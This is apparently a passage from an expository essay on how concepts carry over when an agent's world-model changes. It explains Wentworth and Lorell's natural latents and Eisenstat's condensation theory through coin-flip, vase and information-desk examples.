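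The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always shows whether the first came out mostly heads or mostly tails. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

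Let *X*₁ be the view of a vase from the front and *X*₂ the view from behind. Suppose the old model has a variable for the vase's overall shape, which can be worked out from either view alone and which accounts for what the views have in common. If a particle model makes the same predictions about these views and explains what they have in common, it contains enough information to recover that variable. The concept of the vase therefore carries over to the particle model, even if that model has no separate variable for it.

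A crack that shows only from behind fails the redundancy condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are instead full inspections of the vase today and tomorrow, both reveal the crack and it may qualify. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example, in which one part of a system stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The guarantee depends on how the observations are divided, and the theorem assumes that both agents accept the same division. If no inspection can tell an heirloom from a perfect copy, the guarantee doesn't cover the difference between them under either division.

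The assumption of equal predictions is a bigger obstacle here, because agents usually adopt a new model when it predicts better. De Blanc's two corridors, for instance, imply different numbers of steps from end to end. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the models need to agree only about the two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Classical and quantum physics make nearly the same predictions about a thermometer on a kitchen wall, so "room temperature" could carry over even though the two theories disagree about atoms. But a natural latent doesn't always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them fully determines.

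Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latent variables. Abram Demski's *Condensation* explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Copying the same facts into several notebooks is wasteful when a visitor asks several questions, so information that two answers share belongs in its own notebook, tagged with both questions.

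Eisenstat proved that two perfectly organised sets of notebooks must largely correspond. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* explains that the notebook for any group of questions in one set, together with the more general notebooks above it, determines the matching notebook in the other set. A weaker version of the result holds for sets that are nearly perfectly organised. The summary also shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case.

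Condensation would carry the vase over to the particle model if the old and new models were both used to answer the same questions about it, such as where it is, whether it leaks and how much it weighs, and if both organised the answers well. The facts that these answers share would then be stored in corresponding places in the two models. If the list contained only questions about individual particles, the theorem wouldn't guarantee a notebook about the vase. The designer therefore has to keep the questions fixed while the model changes. Turner's robot, for example, would need to keep answering "Is the floor whole?" after it had learned to see tiles. The theorem could then help it find the facts about the floor in its new model, but someone would still have to decide whether 99 tiles count as a whole floor.
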